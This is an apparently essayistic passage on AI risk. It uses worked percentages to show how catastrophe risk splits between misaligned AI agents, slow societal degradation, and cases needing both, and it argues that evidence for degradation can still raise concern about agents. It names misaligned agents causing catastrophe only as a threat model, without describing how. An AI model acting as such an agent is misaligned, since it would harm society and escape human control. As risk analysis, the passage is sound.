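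If both dangers are real, the useful question is how much each contributes to the total risk. Suppose someone thinks that over the next 30 years there is a 6 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by agents alone, a 4 per cent chance of one caused by slow degradation alone, and a 2 per cent chance of one that needs both, such as an agent that succeeds only because society is already weak. The total is 12 per cent. Removing dangerous agents would cut that total by 8 points, or 67 per cent, and preventing the degradation would cut it by 6 points, or 50 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because either measure would prevent the catastrophes that need both.

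Suppose drills, outages and audits all suggest that the degradation is twice as dangerous as this person had thought. The chance of a catastrophe from degradation alone rises to 8 per cent, and the chance of one that needs both degradation and agents rises to 4 per cent, for a total of 18 per cent. The share of this risk that involves agents falls from 67 to 56 per cent, but the probability of a catastrophe involving them rises from 8 to 10 per cent. Evidence for the slow account can therefore reduce the sudden account's share of the risk and still be a reason to worry more about misaligned agents.
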